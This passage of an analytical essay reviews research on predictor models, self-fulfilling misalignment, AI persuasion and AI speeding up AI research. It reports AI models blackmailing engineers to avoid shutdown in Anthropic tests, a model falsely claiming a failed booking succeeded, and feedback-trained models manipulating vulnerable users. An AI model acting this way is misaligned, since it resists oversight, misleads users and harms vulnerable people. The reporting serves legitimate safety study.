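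Suppose that the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to such an AI existing now, and that the AI would certainly produce the document the prompt describes. If human researchers had a 1 in 100 chance of writing the document, the probability that the AI is the author is about 9%. If their chance was 1 in 100,000, it is about 99%. These figures depend heavily on the AI being certain to produce the document. If it would do so in only 1 of 100 cases, the 9% falls to about 0.1% and the 99% to 50%. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the danger would then begin only with less likely prompts.

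Training only on older text would lower the starting probability, because a superintelligence was less likely to exist in the past, but the developer would have to give up recent data. If the developer trains on recent data anyway and prompts the model with an invented past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020, the training data will show that no such war happened. The model may then continue the prompt as fiction, or as the work of something that is faking the evidence.

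The prompt could instead make AI authors more likely to be benign, for example by saying that all the major laboratories had adopted a particular safe design. But this requires knowing of a safe design, and anyone who knew of one could build it instead. Hubinger and colleagues think this approach works better as a backup than as the main protection.

Dividing a long project into short pieces makes each request more plausible. But users can't feed one result into the next prompt, because a year's research that appears overnight is a sign of an AI author. Risk also accumulates when the pieces are run separately. If each run has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of imitating a deceptive AI, the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs does so is 63%.

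Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict an AI author. The filter would have to catch nearly everything, and nobody can control exactly what pattern a network learns from the filtered data. A malign AI could also persuade people to write what it wanted.

Two other ideas help only a little. Users could accept only answers that a computer can check, such as formal proofs, but few useful documents take that form. They could also ask the model for advice on how to prompt it safely. Such advice is less improbable than a full solution, but an AI might still be its likely author.

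Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking predictors for less advanced work. They think careful prompting can safely produce work up to the level that a group of very capable people could reach in perhaps five years. If a prompt describes work beyond that level, the model will almost certainly predict that an AI wrote it.

They also worry that a predictor might come to treat its training data as the product of a simulation, and that a future AI running such simulations could then influence its predictions. Changing the prompt doesn't help, because anything a prompt describes could also happen in a simulation. Fixing this would probably require inspecting the network itself.

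All of this concerns an idealised predictor, and they report no case of a model misleading anyone in this way. GPT-3.5 seemed to write from the standpoint of the present even when asked for a text from the future, and it often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 to be inauthentic. A predictor that writes from the present would continue a prompt about a future breakthrough as fiction, which is less useful but also less dangerous. LawZero's Scientist AI avoids part of the problem because it labels documents as claims by their authors and estimates whether a claimed solution is true.

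### Whether predicting a planner takes planning

A model that imitates a planner is only as dangerous as the plans it can produce. Suppose a prompt contains the moves of a chess game played by Stockfish, and the model has to predict Stockfish's next move in a position that has never occurred before. On one view, the model can do this reliably only by searching through possible lines of play, as Stockfish does. If so, a perfect predictor of planners would have to search internally whenever it predicted one.

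The opposing view is that training can turn the results of search into something like habit, as it did for DeepMind's chess network. I think both views are partly right, because that network plays well, but not as well as an engine that searches. Ruling out search would limit the danger mostly where the plan has no close precedent. The same is true when a user asks an oracle for a plan.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that any competent predictor needs some internal optimisation. A predictor can't model the whole world to predict what will appear on a web forum tomorrow, so it has to allocate its computation to what matters for that prediction. But allocating computation is different from choosing outputs for their effects on people, so it would not by itself be runtime consequentialist search.

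Researchers have begun to look for planning inside language models, often with poems, because the second line of a couplet has to end in a rhyme. *ParaScopes* (2025) describes some of the strongest evidence as coming from "Planning in Poems", a demonstration that traced computations through a network. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, a simple probe could read the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break before the second line. The signal was stronger in larger models.

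Ma and Rui then changed the models' internal state at the line break, which affected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. Five attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) accounted for about 90% of that effect. The other models kept relying on the rhyming word in the first line. So a network can contain information about what it will write later without using it, and a probe alone can overstate how much a model plans.

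How far ahead a model looks also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on text from a formal grammar mostly prepared the next few words, while models trained to find paths also held a good deal of information about later steps.

These results show that language models can look ahead to a rhyme or along a route. They don't show that the models search over outcomes at runtime, though models that reason in writing could compare plans in that text. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a user who trusts such reasoning is relying on the model to have imitated a trustworthy reasoner at every step.

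### Stories about AI that misbehaves

An AI assistant is also a character that a model plays, and many texts describe AI that deceives its makers or refuses to be switched off. Models may learn to behave the same way from these texts, a possibility researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test. They trained four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most text about AI using a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the data. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots. AI systems chose harmful actions in one model's synthetic documents and good actions in the other's.

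Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation, told the model that it was an AI assistant, and offered a good action and a bad one. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered their situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and no synthetic documents matched them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any training as a chatbot.

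| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so 45% and 51% show little preference for misbehaviour. The extra documents about harmful AI also made no difference on the textbook questions. There is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm, because the model improved when Tice and colleagues removed it, although their filter removed neutral discussion as well as frightening stories. Adding examples of good behaviour had the largest effect, which carried over to situations that the documents did not cover.

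The four models then went through the same chatbot training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away. They trained only one model of each kind, used two-option questions and left out the reinforcement learning that large companies now use.

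In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a partial replication on a larger model, similar in size to its o4-mini. After the main training, the researchers trained the model on 230,000 of either the good or the bad documents, then trained it to reason. Results on the original questions followed the same order as Tice and colleagues found, with smaller gaps. On more realistic tests, including tasks where the model acted as an agent, the good and bad documents made no consistent difference. In one chat test, the bad documents led to better behaviour than the good ones, which OpenAI couldn't explain. OpenAI used no safety training and says that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few.

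Anthropic got a more positive result two months later. Its earlier tests had put models in fictional dilemmas, and some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to gaps in safety training, which had consisted mostly of chat. When a situation looked like the start of a dramatic story, the model imitated the AI characters in such stories. In another scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement in alignment persisted through reinforcement learning.

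The two companies used different documents, which may explain some of the disagreement. OpenAI's documents described AI systems choosing an action in a particular scenario, while Anthropic's described a whole character and its reasons. On blackmail, one of the two chat tests where OpenAI found a clear difference between good and bad documents, the good documents helped. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), the wider evidence is mixed on whether such effects survive later training.

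The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, a source for some of Tice and colleagues' questions. Critics worried that publishing such scenarios could help cause what they describe. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group replies that later training shapes a model's behaviour much more than its initial training text does. It cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which documents saying that Claude cheats on tasks made Claude cheat more, until fairly simple further training mostly removed the effect. It also argues that one more story adds almost nothing to all the text ever written, and that developers could filter out harmful stories if they turned out to matter.

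This is convincing for situations that the later training covers. One reader objected that a model may return to the characters it learned first when it meets something unfamiliar. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened in the blackmail tests. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a 2025 remark by Evan Hubinger that the problem may become far worse once models class themselves as superhuman AI, because human writing about such systems is much darker.

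The blackmail result also bears on Carlsmith's claim that AI systems that don't seek power won't fight the people trying to stop them. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, a model can resist being shut down because that is what an AI in such a story would do. A real engineer would receive the same threat whatever its cause. But an imitator has less reason to keep resisting than a planner with something at stake, and changing a name or the setting may be enough to end the resistance. Nobody has shown that Claude doesn't search internally, so the tests don't prove that imitation alone can produce this behavior.

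### Whether imitation has a ceiling

Defenders of predictors can reply that a model trained to imitate people should not be much more dangerous than the people it imitates. A model imitating a fraudster uses tricks that police and auditors have dealt with before. Plans that no human would think of should be rare in the model's output, because they are rare in its training data.

The limit is not strict, however, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a maths teacher multiplies 59 by 61 and then writes "3,599 = 59 × 61" on a worksheet. A model that reads from left to right sees 3,599 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Similarly, a scientist may take a month to reach a result that she reports in one sentence, and a model that predicted the sentence would have to reach the result much faster. Training therefore rewards some abilities that the writers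 didn't need, though real models often fail to learn them.

A model also imitates everyone whose writing it was trained on. A chemist may know little about customs law or accounting, but a model can combine in a single answer what chemists, lawyers and accountants have written. o3 outscored most experts on the virology test, which suggests how much a model can gain from this. However, o3 was also trained with reinforcement learning, so imitation may not fully explain its score.

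Speed matters too. A model that writes 50 words a second would draft as much as 150 people writing 20 words a minute each, and its copies don't need to sleep or be recruited. The copies would all share the same weaknesses, though, so 150 of them are less useful than 150 different experts. They would also still have to wait for experimental results and for people to answer emails.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a limit on what people can safely ask for, but a model might be able to do more. Even that limit is high, since a group of very capable people with five years to work could plan a serious attack as well as do useful research. A user who wanted the attack would also have no reason to stay within the limit.

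## Persuasion learned by imitation

When a clerk steals and writes emails to hide it, the emails protect him only if the auditor believes them. A model that learns to predict such emails therefore learns something about writing believably, and it learns more from sermons, sales letters, election leaflets and charity appeals. Advertisers and campaigners repeat what works and drop what doesn't, so their writing already reflects the results of trial and error.

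Suppose a charity's fundraiser is chatting online with a man who doubts that his £20 will help anyone. She asks a model to write her next message as an experienced fundraiser would. The model describes what £20 pays for, because experienced fundraisers tend to answer such doubts that way. Her instruction selects one of the many styles the model can imitate. The model can write the message without predicting what the man will do next or preferring that he gives.

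### Approval, selection and planning

Persuasive replies can also come from training on human approval, a kind of training that LawZero's rule of consequence invariance forbids. The search happens during training, when people's reactions shape what the model writes, so the finished model can reply without comparing alternatives.

The fundraiser could instead add a reward model, a second network that estimates how far a reply would move the man towards giving. A scaffold generates 12 replies with the first model and sends the one the reward model scores highest. The system as a whole then searches over outcomes, one message at a time, even though the model that writes the replies doesn't. It benefits from choosing among several answers, as people do when they query an oracle repeatedly.

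A planner looks further ahead, working out for each possible message how the man might answer, what it could write next, and whether the exchange is likely to end in a donation. A model might do this internally or in written reasoning, and only then would the model itself be searching at runtime.

Published planners rely on program code for much of this. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) describes GDP-Zero, which uses the kind of tree search that game-playing programs use. Its code prompted ChatGPT to suggest the next conversational move, write the message, play the listener and estimate how willing that listener would be to donate. The code repeated these steps many times and chose the move it had explored most.

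Planning helped a little. ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred the planned reply to its own reply without planning 51% of the time when the search ran ten simulations and 59% when it ran 50. The longer search took 740 seconds. In a small human test, 40 people rated the planner and 35 rated plain ChatGPT. Raters found the planner more convincing (4.38 against 4.10 out of 5) and less manipulative. Their stated chance of donating was 79% with the planner and 73% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

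Developers can also move the planning into training. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes training a model in long simulated conversations, probing the simulated listener's beliefs along the way and using changes in them as the reward. A model trained this way might argue with some foresight without looking ahead at runtime, much as DeepMind's chess network learned from Stockfish's evaluations.

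### Which methods move opinions most

The largest experiments on AI persuasion compare several of these methods. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with a language model. They tested 19 models, from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model arguing for one side, and rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that had no such conversation.

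GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written. The table shows how much other changes increased persuasion.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the main training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Reward model picks the reply, open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model picks the reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
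| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Further training on successful conversations | 0.3 |

The last row is the closest test of whether imitation makes a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, and the gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change someone's mind, and using it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies did clearly help. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It helped commercial models less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice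 to matter much.

Selection improved on imitation, but most of the effect was present without it. A model told only to "be as persuasive as you can" moved opinions by 8.3 points on average. Telling it to use facts, which changed only its style, raised the average to 10.6 points. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the plain instruction. One was deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the other person's views, and the other was presenting the policy in terms of the listener's moral values.

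Personalisation had little effect, although people have worried a lot about AI that tailors its arguments to each voter. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the participant's opinion and reasons, and in some experiments also age, party and other details. No version added more than one point to the persuasive effect. If the models had been working out how a particular person would react, knowing more about that person should have helped more.

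### More claims and more false ones

The models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasiveness between all the versions tested.

The most persuasive versions were also less accurate. When told to argue with facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and automated fact-checking rated 62% of them accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were rated accurate. The 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive shifted opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed. These conversations contained about 22 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate, so a participant saw six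 or seven false claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of pressure to supply many facts, because the model apparently runs out of true ones it can recall. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods are bad for the listener, but they can arise without any intent to deceive.

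### Debaters, canvassers and real donations

These experiments compared models with each other. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with competitive and professional persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They released the paper in June 2026 and later added a follow-up from September. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations, each with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

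The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policies. The researchers recruited random online workers, the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. A later experiment added 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

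| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead was measured only within the second experiment, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. For that experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They made more claims per conversation afterwards, but their improvement could have been due to chance.

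Speed explains much of the gap. The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants also couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up. Their sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

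The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio is uncertain, but the AI clearly raised more. But the stakes were very low, and someone who gives away 20 pence of a bonus might not set up a monthly donation.

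### Whether the persuaders planned

Hackenburg and colleagues describe no planner in the 2026 experiments. They told the models to argue with information or, in the donation experiment, to explain what a gift achieves, and the models replied almost at once. GDP-Zero's smallest search, with five simulations, took 18 seconds on 2023 models. Replies that fast leave little time for such a search, although a network could still look ahead internally in a single pass.

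Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested more directly whether a model persuades by working out what is in the listener's mind. In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows everything about the proposals, but the target knows only part. If the target learns two particular facts, it picks the persuader's favourite, but if it learns everything, it picks a different proposal. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and wants, then reveal only the right facts.

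The persuader could see the target's knowledge and values on the screen in half the games and had to ask about them in the other half. The target was a program that responded only to relevant facts in the first experiment, a person playing an assigned role in the second, and a person with their own opinions in the third. The table shows how often OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and human persuaders succeeded.

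| Target | Target's mind | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| People in a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People in a role | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| People with own views | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with own views | Shown | 94% | 54% |

o3 did no better than chance (about 10%) against the program when it had to find out for itself what the target knew. It told the target twice as many facts as human persuaders did and asked fewer questions. With human targets, it succeeded about as often as human persuaders, or more often, while asking almost no questions (0.4 per game in the hidden games of the second experiment). The human targets often volunteered what they cared about, and they may have been happy to go along with the persuader when they lost nothing by it.

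Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning around their mental states, and they suggest that memorised arguments and rhetoric may be enough. But they excluded about 60% of the games in the two experiments with people, and the 94% figure comes from only 18 games. o3 might also have failed against the program because it poorly remembered what the target had revealed, or because it had trouble with a partner that reveals so little. o3 dates from April 2025, so a 2026 model might pass the test that o3 failed.

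Even so, the results fit those of the larger experiments. Much of persuasion seems to come from producing relevant arguments quickly, which a predictor can do. Carlsmith lists persuasion among the advanced capabilities that confer real power, but a system could have that capability without the planning and strategic awareness that his argument also requires. It would have no side of its own and would argue for whichever one its user chose.

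### Flattery that nobody intended

Models can also influence people without being asked to persuade anyone. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users, flatter them and endorse what they do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. After even a brief exchange with a sycophantic model, people were less willing to repair a quarrel, more certain that they were right and more trusting of the model.

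Training on approval can produce persuasion even if neither the model nor its developer aims for it. If people give higher ratings to replies that take their side, training makes such replies more common. Users then return to the model that agrees with them, and their approval goes into the next round of training. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve users' well-being, argues that models trained this way come to confuse comforting people with endorsing their beliefs.

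Agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that her colleagues are plotting against her. She assumes that a chatbot would agree with her 80% of the time if she were right and 40% of the time if she were wrong. Each time it agrees, the odds double, so after five agreements her estimate reaches 78%. But the chatbot would have agreed whether or not she was right, so its agreement was not evidence of a plot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) studies such loops with simulated users who update their beliefs correctly. It also cites a support group, the Human Line Project, that has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots led people to become very confident in outlandish beliefs.

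Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) show in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how training a model for user approval can harm vulnerable users in particular. They started with a small Llama model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers retrained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

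In one setting, the model acted as a therapist to people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Some simulated users approved of replies that encouraged them, and their background notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the therapist. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Each therapy conversation contained a single reply, so the model had no later turns to plan for. Training on users' approval was enough to produce manipulation aimed at particular people.

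In another setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to prevent such behaviour, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The models often passed standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When the researchers let the models write private reasoning, some of it looked like strategic manipulation, but mostly the models made excuses for behaviour that training had rewarded.

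The users were simulated, and their notes made the vulnerable ones fairly easy to identify. Real users give subtler signs, though they also tell chatbots a lot about themselves. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is much less than 2%, but it was about 560,000 people a week. The estimate doesn't show that the chatbot caused or worsened their condition.

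### Fading effects and unwilling listeners

Most of the persuasive effect in these experiments did not last. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a follow-up five to ten months after the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared for both after about four and a half months.

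The researchers also paid the participants, who had agreed to take part. In 2026 they typically spent 14 minutes discussing politics with a stranger, while many people outside a study would close the window. If one person in 100 in a target audience stayed for the whole conversation, and their opinions shifted by 12.9 points, the audience's average would move by about 0.13 points, and by 0.02 points some months later. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people a message reaches usually matters more than how persuasive it is. Political advertising has small effects for similar reasons, and AI doesn't increase the amount of attention people have to spare.

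Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots each week, sometimes to discuss politics, whereas a campaign would have to seek them out. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether each one fades as before. Labeling messages as AI-written doesn't seem to offer much protection, since it has not made them less persuasive.

Opposing campaigns could use the same model, which might cancel out some of its influence. Hackenburg and colleagues think that power would then pass to the companies that supply it, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. A cheap, persuasive model could also help a small charity compete with a rich one.

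The same ability can help people who hold false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. As with other AI persuasion, this probably works because a model can quickly produce relevant evidence about each claim a believer raises. But Costello and other colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. A developer can make the helpful use more likely by training for accuracy, which won't necessarily make a model less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models in 2025 to copy successful conversations, the models' claims became more accurate and their effect on opinions stayed about the same.

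## How AI that only answers questions speeds the building of AI agents

AI developers ask models for code, for ideas about which experiment to run next and for help with chip designs, and good answers let them finish AI agents sooner. A system with no goals can therefore lead to systems with goals sooner. Developers may also turn the answering system itself into an agent, because customers will pay more for one.

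### The speed-up formula

Suppose a research team spends half its time writing code, and a model lets it write code five times as fast. The rest of the work takes as long as before. If a model helps with a share *f* of the work and makes that share *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

With *f* = 0.5 and *s* = 5, the overall speedup is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. Even if the model wrote the code instantly, the team would be only twice as fast, because it would still have to do the other half of the work. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

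Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. In an analysis for METR, Kwa (2026) uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which multiplies the speed-up in researchers' own work, raised to the power 0.55, by the growth in computing power, raised to the power 0.45. By this rule, a team that works 1.67 times as fast with the same computing power makes research progress only 1.32 times as fast.

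Even then, AI progress as a whole speeds up by less, because much of it comes from buying more chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each year computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same task to a third. Together, these are equivalent to about 11 times as much computing power every year. If faster research improved only the algorithms, their threefold gain would become about 4.3-fold and the total about 16-fold. Progress that would have taken ten years would then take about 8.7. This rough estimate leaves out AI's help with chip design, such as AlphaEvolve's circuit for Google, and assumes that new ideas don't get harder to find.

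### Completion and chat

The oldest of these tools suggest the next few lines of code as a programmer types. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) cites an experiment with one of them, GitHub Copilot, in which developers finished a programming task 55.8% faster than a control group. If that means they took 55.8% less time, *s* is about 2.3, and a team that spends half its time coding would work about 1.4 times as fast. The paper also cites an average productivity gain of 14% among customer-support staff who used generative AI.

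Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives less evidence of a speedup from models that only suggest code. From 2023, the company's engineers copied short pieces of code from chatbots into their own files, but the lines each engineer added to the company's code per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. That number began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself.

This fairly direct evidence suggests that answer-only models sped up coding in AI development very little. But the models of 2023 and 2024 were much weaker than those of 2026, so a current answer-only model would presumably help more. Counting lines of code also leaves out any help the models gave with ideas.

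### From chat to agents

METR's 2025 trial tested tools that were partway between chat and agents. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then, many developers were using agents that write and run code on their own. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

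METR considers the new figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, since the missing people and tasks are likely to be those that AI helps most.

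Other estimates for agents are much higher but rely on weaker methods. METR (2026) analysed transcripts of seven of its staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimated that it sped up their tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR calls this a soft upper bound, because people also use agents for work that wouldn't otherwise have been worth doing.

METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers about the value of their work as well as its speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

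### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain and that the staff's estimates are probably too high. All these figures concern agents, and no outsider has checked them.

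An increase in code doesn't bring an equal increase in finished work. Anthropic notes that programmers saved about a billion changes to GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's software, in 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026. That is about 14 times the earlier rate, and the number of finished programs is very unlikely to have grown that much. Inside Anthropic, people now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it and have more ideas than they can pursue.

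Kwa estimates how much more research the eightfold rise represents. If researchers spent half their time coding and kept the same mix of work, the speed-up formula would let them at most double their output of code, so they must be writing much more code for each idea. Kwa's simplest model assumes that extra code is still useful, though each addition is worth less than the last. Under this model, researchers would produce √8, or about 2.8, times as much useful output. By Greenblatt's rule, that would make research 1.77 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling its overall pace of progress.

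Kwa also gives reasons why 2.8 may be too high. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, researchers produce only about 2.1 times as much. Some of the code, such as a program that draws a diagram of a project's tasks, may also be barely useful, and people may write it because working with AI is fun. Kwa's estimate is about 2.5, and he says others at METR disagree with him.

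### Whether the gains feed on themselves

Faster research could produce better models, which would speed up research again. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

where *a* is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of better ones, *b* is the effect of an AI system's ability on discovery, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on that ability. To take invented values, if *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, the total is 0.7. Each improvement then makes the next one easier to find, but by too little to keep up the rate of growth, which slows unless developers add staff or chips.

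One estimate is that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests, made AI research at least 15% more productive. The estimated gain since the launch of coding agents is about 9% per point, though it has been rising. The estimate is rough and relies partly on engineers' reports of their own productivity. It also concerns agents, so a developer using only models that answer questions would probably be further below the 15% threshold.

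### Advice on the next experiment

Answer-only models may help more with choosing experiments than with writing code, since choosing well saves both time and computing power. Anthropic tested this kind of advice on 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than what the researcher had done 64% of the time.

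At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A researcher in the middle of a session doesn't know which kind of moment it is. On these figures, always following the advice would beat the researcher's own choices more than half the time only if more than about two-thirds of the moments were wrong turns. But the advice could help a researcher who is already stuck and can recognise a good suggestion, and a wasted week of computing is expensive. The result also depends on one copy of Claude judging another.

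### Why tools lose to agents

Developers can also build an agent by converting the answer-only model. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition makes this almost inevitable, first on economic grounds. Customers want results, and advice is only a substitute. Someone who asks for directions would rather have a car that drove them there. Keeping a person in charge of each step also slows the process. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, better software can never make those decisions more than twice as fast.

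A person who acts on an AI's answers may eventually make the results worse. When people and computers first played chess as teams, grandmasters chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the people mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, sometimes errors as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. At that point, a team or company that removes the person beats one that doesn't. YouTube made a similar change when it replaced a model that predicted the next video with one trained to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The new model's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years.

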